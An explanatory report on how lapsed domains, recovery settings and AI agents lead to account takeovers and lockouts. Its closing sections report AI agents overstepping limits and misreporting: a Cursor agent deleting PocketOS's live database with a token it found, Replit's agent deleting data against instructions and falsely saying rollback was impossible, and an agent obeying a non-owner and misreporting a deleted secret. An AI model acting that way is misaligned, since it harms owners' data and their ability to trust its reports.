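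If a stranger buys a lapsed domain, sets up Google's business email on it and recreates a former employee's address, a service that checks only the address and domain will treat the stranger as that employee. A service that checks the ID number Google assigns to each account can distinguish the new account from the old one.

In January 2025, Dylan Ayrey, chief executive of Truffle Security, a company that searches for exposed passwords and keys, published *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*. The article describes how he bought the domain of a failed startup and got into former employees' accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and a personnel system that held social security numbers. He didn't gain access to anything Google itself had stored for the old company.

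Ayrey compared a database of startups with the domains on sale and found 116,481 that had belonged to failed companies, according to SC Media's *Millions of online accounts tied to failed startups can be taken over*. His estimate of more than 10 million exposed accounts is much less certain, because he assumed that each startup had 10 employees over its lifetime and used 10 services. He also says that only half of startups use Google for email, which would reduce the total to about 5.8 million. Nobody has measured how often the method works. Ayrey described buying only one domain, and SC Media reports that the services only sometimes let him into an existing account.

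Google closed Ayrey's report within two days as something it wouldn't fix. In December 2024, after a security conference had accepted his talk on the subject, Google reopened the report, paid him $1,337 and, by his account, said it was working on a fix. It later told SecurityWeek, for *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*, that no fix was necessary because services could already rely on the account number. Google also changed its documentation to tell developers not to identify users by email address, and it advised companies to close their accounts with outside services before shutting down.

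The remaining dispute is about whether the number is as stable as Google says. An engineer at a large technology company told Ayrey that it changed in about 0.04% of logins, or hundreds of users in a week. The company had decided it couldn't rely on the number because those users would have been locked out. SC Media reports 0.4% in what seems to be the same story. Google says it has seen no evidence that the number ever changes.

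Neither side has published data that would settle this. Both could be partly right, because an administrator who deletes an employee's Google account and creates it again would give that person a new number without Google having changed the old one. A service could still check the number and ask for more proof in the few cases where it differs. Ayrey thinks companies won't accept the extra step, since people use this kind of login to avoid extra steps. A former employee can't do much about it, because they don't control the domain and usually can't tell what a service checks.

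### The "ctx" takeover

Like a deleted GitHub username, a lapsed domain can let a stranger change code that other people's programs download. In May 2022 an attacker used an expired email domain to take over ctx, a small package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The package's author had last updated it in 2014.

Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project* records an attempted password reset on 10 May, before the domain had a new holder. The attacker registered the domain at 18:40 on 14 May. Within twelve minutes they had reset the password for the author's PyPI account, which had no second factor, and by 19:18 they had uploaded the first malicious version. It collected settings, which can include passwords and keys for cloud services, from the computers that ran it and sent them to the attacker.

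PyPI learned of the takeover ten days later. By then about 27,000 copies had been downloaded, though Python Security thinks most of the increase over normal levels came from sites that copy everything on PyPI. On 21 May someone had also removed the package's two harmless original files. PyPI's administrators decided not to restore them at that point because deletions are permanent under PyPI's rules.

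### PyPI's defence

Python Security suggested in 2022 that PyPI could watch for expiring domains and freeze the accounts that depended on them. PyPI adopted a milder version three years later. It now checks the domains in its users' email addresses every day. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks the addresses at that domain as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. It did this to more than 1,800 addresses between early June and 18 August 2025, about 1,500 of them in the first batch.

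The timing of PyPI's check is sensible, because redemption normally begins at least 35 days before a stranger can register the name. But PyPI says it can't detect when a domain changes hands without expiring, and it assumes that such transfers are legitimate. The check might also miss a name that a registrar auctions during the grace period, since the name can reach the buyer without entering redemption.

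PyPI's block on email password resets through lapsed domains can also lock out honest authors who let a domain lapse and later forget their password, even if nobody else ever registers the name. PyPI recommends adding a second address at a large provider such as Gmail, but this only helps authors who add one before they're locked out. Blocking the reset still seems right, because PyPI's staff can investigate a claim from a locked-out author but can't recall malicious code from computers that have already run it.

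Accounts with any activity since the start of 2024 have two-factor authentication, so the danger is mainly to authors who stopped logging in before then. They are also the least likely to notice that something is wrong.

### Takeovers in 2026

Other software libraries have had the same problem more recently. popey (2026), in *Malware Peddlers Are Now Hijacking Snap Publisher Domains*, identified at least two expired domains that criminals had used to take over publishers' accounts on the Snap Store, which distributes Linux programs. The criminals then sent out updates that stole cryptocurrency. The author, who used to work for the company that runs the store, points out that users had treated a publisher's long history as a sign of safety, but an attacker who takes over an old account gets that history too.

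The evidence is weaker for node-ipc, a widely used package on npm, the equivalent library for JavaScript. On 14 May 2026 someone used a maintainer's account that had published nothing for four years to upload three malicious versions in 55 seconds. Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, found that the domain of the account's email address had lapsed, and that someone had registered it again on 10 March and set it up to receive mail. Carta infers that the attacker reset the password by email but says he can't prove it from outside npm. The security company Upwind agrees about the likely cause but dates the new registration to 7 May.

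Carta's company sells a tool that had flagged the account as exposed 15 days before the attack. The warning helped the company's customers, but the account could still publish. A dozen people could publish node-ipc, and this account had apparently never done so before the attack. Removing its unused publishing right would have been a simpler protection than monitoring the account holder's domain.

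npm introduced a new safeguard in June. According to GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026), the owner of a very widely used package can't publish for 72 hours after changing the account's email address or using a recovery code for the second factor. npm also sends an alert to the previous address. This should help against a thief who has stolen a password and wants to switch the account to another mailbox. It does less against someone who has bought the domain, because they already receive mail at the address on file and have no need to change it. If they did change it, the alert would go to them.

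### Apps that keep using old domains

A website's owner can remove an outdated address from its pages in minutes, but an app on a phone keeps using the addresses built into it until the user installs an update, which the developer may never produce. Many of these addresses come from other companies' advertising or analytics code, so the developer may not know they are there.

To measure the danger to privacy, Hortea and colleagues ran 11,131 Android apps on 16 phones for ten minutes each, using software that tapped the screen automatically, and recorded which domains received data that could identify the user or the device. The apps contacted 9,182 domains. Of these, 3,420 were due to expire between August 2024 and May 2025, and the team checked their registration records every hour.

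About a quarter of those domains, 861, were renewed only after they had expired. Companies other than the app's developer ran 79% of them. One was t.co, the social network X's link-shortening domain, which 3,052 of the apps contacted. Its registration lapsed for about five hours in April 2025.

The danger to users was smaller than these numbers suggest. Four-fifths of the late renewals came on the day of expiry, and only 14 domains stayed expired for more than a week. Strangers generally can't register a name that soon. Hortea and colleagues also define "downtime" as the gap between two dates in the registration records, which doesn't show that a service stopped working or that anyone else received its data. Their total of 78 billion downloads for the affected apps includes every past installation, even on phones thrown away years ago. Most of the apps were also of types that the team chose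 because they seemed risky, such as smart-home controllers.

Hortea and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had exploited the gaps between expiry and renewal. They found 218 late-renewed domains with records that still pointed to abandoned cloud services, which a stranger might have been able to claim. During the gaps, 34 of these domains received new security certificates, the files that let an app or browser check that it has reached the right server. In one case, a certificate for part of the smart-home company Fibaro's domain appeared 3.7 hours after the domain expired and matched an abandoned record exactly. The timing and the match are suspicious, but cloud companies also issue certificates automatically, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish those from certificates an attacker requested. They found no proof that anyone had stolen data.

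Names that do reach open registration are a more serious problem. Hortea and colleagues cite an earlier study by So and colleagues, which found 41 domains that Android apps were using and that anyone could have registered immediately. Some of them affected apps with more than 100 million downloads. Encryption wouldn't necessarily protect the users, because the new holder of a domain can obtain a valid certificate for it. Apps can refuse any certificate except the ones their developer has chosen, but according to other research, only between 0.9% and 8% do.

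In a case described by Infoblox, a marketing startup gave its customers website code that loaded files from one of the startup's domains. The domain expired after a larger company bought the startup, but major media sites kept the code, and its requests failed unnoticed for years. In February 2026 a criminal group registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware.

### The $20 domain behind .mobi

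Even the records of who holds a domain can depend on a lapsed domain. Each registry has traditionally run a lookup service, called WHOIS, that gives contact details for the holders of domains under its ending. The registry for .mobi moved its service to a new address some years ago, and the old address's domain expired in December 2023.

Researchers at watchTowr bought this domain for about $20. *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* reports that they put a WHOIS server on it on 30 August 2024 to see whether anyone still used the old address. By 4 September the server had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems, including government mail servers and well-known security companies. Programmers had written the old address into their software and never changed it.

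Some certificate authorities, the companies that issue security certificates, were also using watchTowr's WHOIS server. They could check that a customer controlled a domain by sending a confirmation link to the contact address listed in WHOIS. watchTowr's server returned watchTowr's own address for every domain. When the researchers tested this with GlobalSign, the authority offered to send them the confirmation link for microsoft.mobi. A criminal who controlled the server could have obtained certificates to impersonate .mobi sites whose holders had renewed their own domains on time.

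## How can one lost credential lock a person out of everything else?

Holders of .mobi domains were at risk because of a lapsed domain that most of them had probably never heard of. People's own accounts also depend on each other in ways that are easy to overlook. A password reset for one account usually goes to another, which may need a code from a phone, so one loss can lead to others.

In 2019 the computer scientists Sven Hammann, Saša Radomirović, Ralf Sasse and David Basin introduced the account access graph, a diagram of these dependencies. Its points are accounts, devices and secrets such as passwords, and an arrow runs from each one to whatever it helps open. Opening something may require several of these together or any one of them. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with coloured arrows. Things whose arrows share a colour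 are needed together, and each colour is a separate way in. *PyTac* (Cooper, 2024) gives the example of a phone. To unlock it, the owner needs the phone itself and either a fingerprint or a password.

Too few connections in an account access graph can lock out the owner, although too many help thieves. Radomirović (2025), in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, notes that missing connections have led people to accidentally lose important accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

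### Ruth's accounts

Suppose Ruth keeps her password manager's file only on her phone and laptop. Her email address is at her own domain, which she renews through a registrar account. She banks online. Her laptop stays signed in to her email, and an app on her phone generates login codes.

| To get into | Ruth needs |
|---|---|
| Password manager | The master password, which she remembers, and either device |
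| Email | A working domain, and either the laptop or the password manager |
| Registrar account | Either the password manager and the phone, or just email, for a reset link |
| Bank | The phone, and either the password manager or email |
| Domain, once it has expired | The registrar account |

To work out what Ruth can still open after a loss, we start with a list of only the things she has left. We go through the table, adding every account whose requirements are met by what is on the list, and repeat this until a pass through the table adds nothing new. She has lost any account that is still not on the list.

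Say she drops her phone in a river. She still has the laptop, the master password and a working domain, so she can open the password manager and her email, and use her email to get into the registrar account. She can't get into her bank account because every login requires a code from the phone. If the bank has a branch that accepts her passport, she will regain access within days.

Now suppose the domain expires before she has set up a new phone. She still has the laptop and the master password, but they open only the password manager. It contains her registrar password, but the registrar also requires a code from the phone. The registrar offers to email her a reset link instead, but the link goes to an address at the expired domain. That address will work again only if she renews the domain, and she can't renew it without getting into the registrar account.

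She has now lost access to her bank, email, registrar account and domain. Unless the registrar's staff accept other proof of her identity, she will lose the domain permanently once the registrar can no longer restore it. A registrar that accepted renewal payments without a login would also break this circular dependency.

The circle is hard to spot in advance. On the registrar's settings page, Ruth's account appears to have two independent ways in. If the domain had expired while she still had the phone, she would have logged in with the password and a code, renewed the domain and soon had her email back. The circle locks her out only if the domain is down when she can't log in normally.

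The order of the calculation matters for the same reason. Someone who began by assuming that Ruth could read her email would conclude that she could reset the registrar password, renew the domain and therefore read her email. Each step follows from the one before, but she can't take the first without the email access she has lost.

### The fewest losses that lock someone out

For any account, we can look for the smallest set of losses that would leave its holder with no way to regain access. Ruth would be locked out of her registrar account if she lost her phone and either her domain or her laptop. Losing her phone alone would lock her out of her bank account, unless the branch will help, in which case she would have to lose her passport too.

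Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, use a score to estimate how many losses would lock a person out of an account. They list every route into the account, including only the items each route needs. Each item gets a value of 1 divided by the number of routes that use it. The score is the sum of the lowest values in each route. In their example, a person can get in with a phone, or with a tablet and a remembered password. Each item appears in one route, so the score is 1 + 1 = 2, and it takes two losses to lock the person out. When routes share items, the score can be lower than the true number, but a score of 1 always means that one loss is enough.

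Security advice often changes this number. Suppose Ruth's registrar starts to require a code from her phone even after an emailed reset. This is a good defence against someone who steals her unlocked laptop, since access to her email is no longer enough to take over the account. But every way into the account now requires the phone, so losing it locks her out. If she prints a backup code that works in place of the phone, she can again survive any single loss.

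The table assumes that a thief gets Ruth's devices unlocked but doesn't know her master password.

| The registrar accepts | Fewest losses that lock Ruth out | What a thief needs to steal |
|---|---|---|
| Password and phone code, or an emailed reset alone | Two, such as the phone and the domain | The laptop |
| Password or emailed reset, always with a phone code | One: the phone | The laptop and the phone |
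| The same, with a phone code or the printed code | Two, such as the phone and the printed code | The laptop, and either the phone or the printed code |

Adding a second factor means that Ruth and the thief each need one more credential to get in, while adding a backup gives either of them another way in. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs*, by Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, extends the graphs to show how access changes as people add and remove credentials. Given a record of who holds which credentials, the same calculation shows what either the owner or an attacker can access.

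Neither change always works as expected. If Ruth photographs the printed code with her phone and throws away the paper, losing the phone will mean losing the backup too. An extra factor does little against thieves if an easier route stays open. Cooper points out that a phone that opens with either a fingerprint or a password gains almost nothing from a new option that requires both.

### How many people are one loss away

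In January 2023 Büttner and Gruschka surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users, about half in the United States and half in Germany. A single loss could have locked out 10 of the Google users and 17 of the Apple users. Losing the phone would have been enough for all 10 Google users and 16 of the 17 Apple users. One of those Google users also needed a memorised password, so forgetting it would have locked that person out too. Only eight of the 94 Google users had backup codes.

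The true figures could be higher or lower. Büttner and Gruschka left out Apple's recovery contacts and customer service, which would rescue some people. They also didn't trace how participants got into their recovery email accounts, so they would have missed a circle like Ruth's. The sample was small and dates from before Google accepted passkeys, but dependence on one phone seems fairly common.

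In the same survey, most of the Google accounts had low security by Büttner and Gruschka's measure, mainly because a recovery email address gave a weaker way in. None got the top rating, which required adding a security key and turning off every recovery method. An account set up that way would be very hard to steal, but its owner could very easily lose access to it.

Hammann and colleagues studied people's accounts as a whole by interviewing 20 people, probably mostly students, in early 2020 and drawing a graph for each, with 30 to 59 points. In 14 of the 20 graphs, a device gave access to more than anything else, and in eight of these the device was the phone. Losing something that opens many accounts isn't necessarily a disaster, though. One participant's fingerprint ranked highest because it unlocked a phone, a tablet and a laptop, but a PIN also unlocked the phone, so a cut finger would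 only have been a nuisance.

Seven of the 20 participants had at least one circle. In three of the circles, email accounts served as each other's recovery address. This helps someone who forgets one of the passwords, and locks them out only if they can't get into any of the accounts without going through another. Another participant kept their password manager's file in cloud storage and the cloud storage password in that file. This worked as long as some device stayed signed in. Otherwise, unless they could reset the cloud password another way, they would have needed the password in the file to download the file.

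Two participants had actually been locked out. One moved to another country, lost the old phone number and couldn't get into either of two email accounts for 30 days. The other changed phones and waited two months to get back into a gaming account. Both eventually regained access, but we can't tell from 20 interviews how often people don't.

### What websites do when the phone is gone

Whether a lost phone means a lost account depends largely on the website. Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023), in *We've Disabled MFA for You*, opened accounts on 71 sites, switched on a second factor, and a week later tried to get back in without it. When they had to ask for help, they said they had lost a bag with their phone and wallet. They regained 37 accounts, lost 30, and got no reply from the other four sites.

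The losses probably overstate the danger to ordinary users. The researchers acted as if their backup codes were gone too, and they lost 13 accounts because they refused to send identity documents. Their accounts were also new and barely used, so they had no order history or payments to prove ownership. Even so, 10 sites refused on principle to let them in without the original factor or the backup, and the researchers found no way to contact another six.

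The researchers regained 37 accounts, and access to their email was enough for 26 of them. This helps someone who has lost a phone, but it also helps a thief who has broken into their mailbox. On two sites meant for teams, staff wrote to the account's owner for permission to turn off the second factor. The researchers were the only users of their accounts, so they received and approved the requests themselves.

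Only 16 of the 71 sites explicitly warned users during setup that losing the second factor could mean losing the account permanently. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 sites and found that about a quarter had no public information on recovery. Some of those sites may show it only to users who are logged in, so someone locked out can't read it.

### Passkeys

Many sites now offer passkeys in place of passwords. A passkey is a private key that a device creates for one website and uses after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. Some passkeys can never leave the device. In their survey of web authentication, Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) warn that a person who loses such a device can be locked out permanently if they have no other way to sign in.

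Other passkeys are synced, meaning a service such as Apple's or Google's copies them to the owner's other devices. Losing one device then does little harm, but many accounts now depend on the syncing service. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) describes that service as a possible single point of failure if someone compromises it. An owner who loses all their devices at once has a similar problem, because they have to get back into the service before they can use any of the passkeys.

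These services use end-to-end encryption for the passkeys, so recovery codes and PINs matter more. Blessing and colleagues mention users who screenshot a recovery code, which their phone then uploads to the cloud storage the code is supposed to unlock. They also cite a survey of 281 users of an encrypted email service, in which only 14.8% had saved their recovery code in more than one place and a few had not saved it at all. People who choose encrypted email are probably more careful than average.

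Companies are more optimistic. In the FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys Global Consumer and Workforce Report* (2026), 89% of organisations said they were confident they could restore access after someone lost a passkey. The alliance promotes passkeys, and the figure measures confidence, not successful recoveries. It may still be roughly right for employees, because an administrator can often let them back in, but Ruth doesn't have an administrator.

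### Facebook locks itself out

Organisations can also create circular dependencies. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. According to Facebook (2021), staff doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of the network linking its data centres, but the command disconnected them all. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug.

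Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. They all did so at once, and nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

The engineers couldn't connect to the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down as well. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate needed DNS, which had gone down with the network. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees lost their email and internal messaging, and that some couldn't enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working.

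They broke the circular dependency by going to the machines in person. This was slow because Facebook had made the data centres hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even with physical access. After restoring the network, they brought services back gradually because a sudden jump in electricity demand could have caused new failures. Facebook had practised for large outages, but never for the loss of the whole network between its data centres.

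Facebook defended its strict security as worth an occasional slow recovery. That seems reasonable for the doors, which delayed recovery by some hours. The failure of the emergency network is harder to excuse, because a backup that fails with the main system is no better than Ruth's photograph of her printed code. A former IBM security expert told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming that one auditing tool was a single point of failure.

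The outage was unlikely to be permanent because Facebook owned the buildings, its staff could get inside, and nothing they needed for the repair had been destroyed. A company that rents its servers from a cloud provider can't send its own engineers to them, so it depends on the provider's staff to restore its access. If the only key to its encrypted data is gone, even physical access to the disks wouldn't recover the data.

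## How could an AI agent that manages credentials and accounts cause a permanent lockout?

Many companies now let AI agents manage the servers they rent, and some people have begun giving agents their logins for email and banking. An agent with that access can make the same mistakes with a key or account as a person. It often works without anyone checking each step, so the owner may learn of a mistake only after it has taken effect.

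### Replacing a secret in the wrong order

Companies regularly replace passwords and keys so that a stolen copy doesn't work forever. Suppose an agent has to replace the administrator key for a company's cloud account:

1. It requests a new key, which the cloud service displays only once.
2. It revokes the old key.
3. It tries to save the new key in the company's password store, but the connection fails.
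4. The session crashes, and the only copy of the new key disappears with it.

The new key is valid, but nobody has it. A second administrator could issue another in a minute. If there isn't one, the company has to convince the provider that it owns the account. If the lost secret was the only key to the company's encrypted backups, nobody can recover them.

A safer order keeps the old secret working until somebody has tested the saved copy of the new one:

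1. Make sure there is another way in, such as a second administrator with a separate login.
2. Find every person and program that uses the old secret.
3. Create the new secret and leave the old one active.
4. Save the new secret somewhere permanent, outside the agent's workspace.
5. Start a fresh session, read the secret back from the saved copy, and check that it can do everything the old one could.
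6. Switch everyone to the new secret.
7. Disable the old one without deleting it, and wait until even the rarest job has run.
8. Delete the old one, if it no longer has any use.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. If the agent tests the copy it still has in memory, the test shows only that the secret works, not that anyone could find it again. The details depend on the kind of secret.

| Secret | Can the old and new ones work side by side? | How to test the new one | When to delete the old one |
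|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Usually | Use the saved copy in a fresh session | After a full cycle of jobs without it |
| Account password | No, the change cancels the old one, so save the new one first | Stay signed in on one device and log in on another | The change does this |
| Encryption key | Yes, but the new key can't read old data | Decrypt a test file with the saved copy | After re-encrypting all the old data, including backups |
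| Cryptocurrency key | Yes, at separate addresses | Restore the wallet from its backup and spend a small amount | Never, because someone may still pay the old address |

If a secret is stolen, the agent has less time to replace it, but it can usually still save and test a replacement within minutes. If a thief is already using the old secret, someone should disable it immediately and rely on the separate login.

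*Why Agent Wallets Keep Losing Money* (Nunes, 2026) describes the closest documented case, which involved $5. The agent at Nunes's start-up set up a cryptocurrency wallet using a Coinbase tool. Two days later, a new login created a second, empty wallet without warning, and the tool had no command for listing wallets or switching back to the first. Nunes's team spent five hours on the problem and had to write a program to find the old wallet's record on the disk. Logging in with the original email then restored access.

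Nunes writes that there was "no user error", but his timeline shows that the second login used a "different email flow". He warns that the money would have been lost for good if the computer had failed, because the tool couldn't export the key. That is plausible, though he doesn't report trying the original login on another machine.

### Deleting something that looks unused

Suppose an agent has to reduce a company's cloud bill. It finds an encryption key that costs about a dollar a month and that nobody has used for 90 days, so it schedules the key for deletion with the shortest waiting period. The key protects seven years of tax records, which nobody opens except during an audit. Nothing tries to use the key during the waiting period, so no alarm goes off, and the records become unreadable when the key is deleted.

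Accounts and files can also look useless when they are still needed. A mailbox that has received nothing for a year may be the recovery address for a much more important account. An old backup folder may contain the only wallet file that opens with the password its owner remembers.

Agents can also delete far more than intended. In the unverified Reddit post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a user reported asking an agent to clean up an old software project. The agent's deletion command also named the user's whole home folder, which on a Mac includes the keychain file that stores passwords.

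### Creating a key in a temporary workspace

Agents often work in a temporary environment that a cloud service wipes when the job ends, along with any key stored only there. Cobo's *The $2 Lost in "Shadow Custody"* (2026) describes a test in which a user told an agent to buy $2 worth of tokens on Polymarket, a betting site. The user's wallet divided control of its key among several parties, and the agent wrongly concluded that such a wallet couldn't produce the signature Polymarket required. It generated its own private key, moved the $2 to a new address and bought the tokens from there. The user's balance showed zero, and the user found out about the new address only by asking where the tokens were.

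Cobo warns that a key like this may exist only in the agent's working memory and vanish when the session ends. It doesn't report that this happened in the test, and it has an interest in the warning because it sells wallets, but the danger is real. If the session had ended before anyone saved the key, the tokens would have been as unreachable as James Howells's bitcoins, and the agent would still have reported a successful purchase.

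### Removing the last administrator

Suppose a company tells an agent to remove administrator rights from everyone who has left. The agent checks the three administrator accounts against the staff directory. Two belong to people who have left. The third, "ops-admin", is a shared login that was never in the directory, so the agent removes its rights too. The agent's own authority came from ops-admin, so it can't undo the change, and nobody else can appoint an administrator.

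An agent can also cause a permanent lockout more slowly by changing recovery details. For example, it might rent a phone number to receive login codes and register it as the account's recovery number. This works until the rental ends, and then the codes go to whoever gets the number next.

An AI agent can permanently lock a company out of a blockchain program by losing the key to its only administrator address. The program will keep running, but nobody will be able to change it. A cloud provider can usually appoint a new administrator once the company has proved its identity, but a blockchain program may have no provider that can do this.

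### Missing a notice

An agent can also lock someone out by doing nothing. Suppose it sorts its owner's email and files a domain registrar's renewal warnings under advertising because the same company also sends special offers. The payment card on file has expired, so the domain lapses.

An agent explicitly told to renew the domain may also fail to do so. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran several agents for two weeks using OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns an AI model into a personal assistant. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, partly because of bugs that a later version addressed. A missed task may produce no error message, and because renewal happens only once a year, the owner has few chances to notice that the schedule is broken.

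### Getting an account suspended

A provider may suspend an account if an agent breaks its rules or behaves in a way that looks like fraud. In February 2026, Google restricted people who had been using OpenClaw to access Google's AI models through its programming tool, Antigravity. VentureBeat reported that some users, including people who had connected OpenClaw to Gmail, said on social media that they had lost access to their Google accounts.

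Google soon reversed the restrictions. A message in the forum thread *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent* announced an automatic unban for all affected accounts. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google said on 27 February that it was welcoming everyone back and would provide clear steps for restoring accounts in future. Google still prohibits using an Antigravity login with outside tools. It isn't clear how many people lost their whole account rather than just the AI service.

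### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the best-known accident involving an agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that Railway, which hosted his data, promoted its service for AI agents on 23 April 2026, "the day before our incident", so the deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted his account on X the next day, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

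The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the cloud equivalent of a disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file.

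Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he hadn't realised it could do anything else. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the volume holding the live database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were lost too. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its safety rules. This reply, which Crane presents as a confession, is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation even if it doesn't match what led to the action. The rule the agent quoted was also about git, a tool for managing code, not about databases. The fact that Crane hadn't asked for the deletion is better evidence, since he knew what he had asked for.

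On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The company whose database an AI agent deleted did recover its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces a post from Monday 27 April in which Crane said Railway's chief executive had just told him of the recovery. Articles that rely on Crane's first post leave this out because he wrote that post two days earlier.

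Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer got all of its data back. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not customers set up their own. He implies that the data came from there but doesn't quite say so. The deletion had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

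If a complete copy survived throughout, PocketOS lost access to its data for three days but never lost the data. Crane couldn't see or restore the copy, so recovery depended on whether Railway could and would restore it. Other customers can't count on the same help, since Railway intends those backups for hardware failures and natural disasters. In a later forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted a database cited the PocketOS case and asked for the same help.

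### Replit

The PocketOS case resembles one from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin asked whether he could go back to an earlier version. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent replied that this was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried anyway and reported on 19 July that "the rollback did work". The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already said a rollback would reverse database changes.

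The agent's false answer could have done more harm than the deletion, because someone who believes that recovery is impossible may write new data over the old or let a waiting period run out without contacting the provider. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's statements. An owner should check any such statement against the provider's documentation and with its staff.

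### Has an agent permanently locked anyone out?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an AI agent permanently locking a person or company out of an account, a wallet or encrypted data. The reported incidents are near misses and data deletions, some of which were reversed.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a near miss in which an agent called Ash wiped its whole email setup to delete one message. A researcher who was not Ash's owner had told it a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped the setup with the researcher's approval and reported that the secret was gone. But it had removed only its own connection to the mailbox. The owner could still see the message on the email provider's website, and he reinstalled the software by hand.

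The agent had therefore locked itself out and left the secret in place, at the request of someone with no authority over it. The owner kept his access because an outside provider hosted the mailbox and he could log in without the agent. If the only copy of the mail had been on the agent's machine, the same command could have destroyed that copy.

The largest loss in these cases wasn't a lockout either, because the agent's key still worked after it gave its tokens away. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the programmer who writes as pashpashpash describes giving an OpenClaw agent a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply. After a crash, the agent started a new session without any information about that gift. It bought about $300 worth of the token to give to someone on X, found 52 million tokens in the wallet, and sent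 them all, worth roughly $450,000 at the market price.

The public record probably misses some cases. Crane and Lemkin had large audiences and a good reason to complain, while someone who lost $2 in a temporary wallet might not even notice. But many of the accidents reported online are unconfirmed, and people often post before they have tried every way to regain access.

### What agents add to human error

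People were causing this kind of damage long before they had AI agents. A blank field led to the deletion of UniSuper's servers, and a maintenance command took Facebook offline. Ordinary software causes it too. Chow (2026) warned in *Wallet Migration Failure May Delete Unrelated Wallet Files* that a bug in two versions of Bitcoin's main software could delete every file in the wallet folder.

Agents make some of these accidents more likely because they move from one step to the next without the pauses in which a colleague might ask what they are doing. At PocketOS, the agent went from a mismatched credential to a deletion without anyone seeing the steps in between. That mattered more than the nine seconds the deletion took, since a person can also send a deletion request in nine seconds. A one-week waiting period makes up for most of this speed, provided that someone is looking.

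AI agents can also search thousands of files for a credential that works. The PocketOS agent found a token that its owner had stored for another purpose, whereas a contractor who lacked permission to delete a disk would normally ask for it. An agent can potentially use any forgotten credential on the machine where it runs, so its real authority may be much wider than its owner thinks.

Memory loss is the agent problem most specific to lockouts. A person who moves a key usually has some idea, years later, of where it went, but an agent may lose everything that existed only in its conversation. OpenClaw keeps notes in files and prompts the agent to save important facts before it shortens a long conversation, but pashpashpash's session crashed before the saving step could run. The new session started with the agent's instructions and personality but without its knowledge of the wallet's contents.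 If the agent had created a key in the old session without writing down where it was, that knowledge would have been lost too.

An agent that keeps notes in files can remember where credentials are stored better than a person can, as long as it writes the location down before doing anything irreversible. But agents can usually edit their own notes, and a note in a temporary workspace is lost when the workspace is deleted.

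Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. He gives no data, but a Railway customer later reported something similar in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026). According to this unverified report, Railway's agent attached an empty volume in place of the original during a recovery attempt in May.

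### Are permissions to blame?

Many engineers object that the problem isn't specific to agents. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that such disasters are failures of tools. Railway's system would have carried out the same request from an ordinary deployment script. It also deleted volumes immediately when a program made the request, but gave people using the dashboard 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to requests from programs.

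Crane also blamed permissions, but overstated the problem slightly by saying that every Railway token had full power over everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds of token, including one limited to a single project and environment, but admits that the process for creating them steered people towards too much access. According to The Daily WTF, even the narrowest kind could do anything within its environment. A token for changing web addresses in the live system could still delete the live database, so Crane couldn't have solved the problem just by choosing a narrower token.

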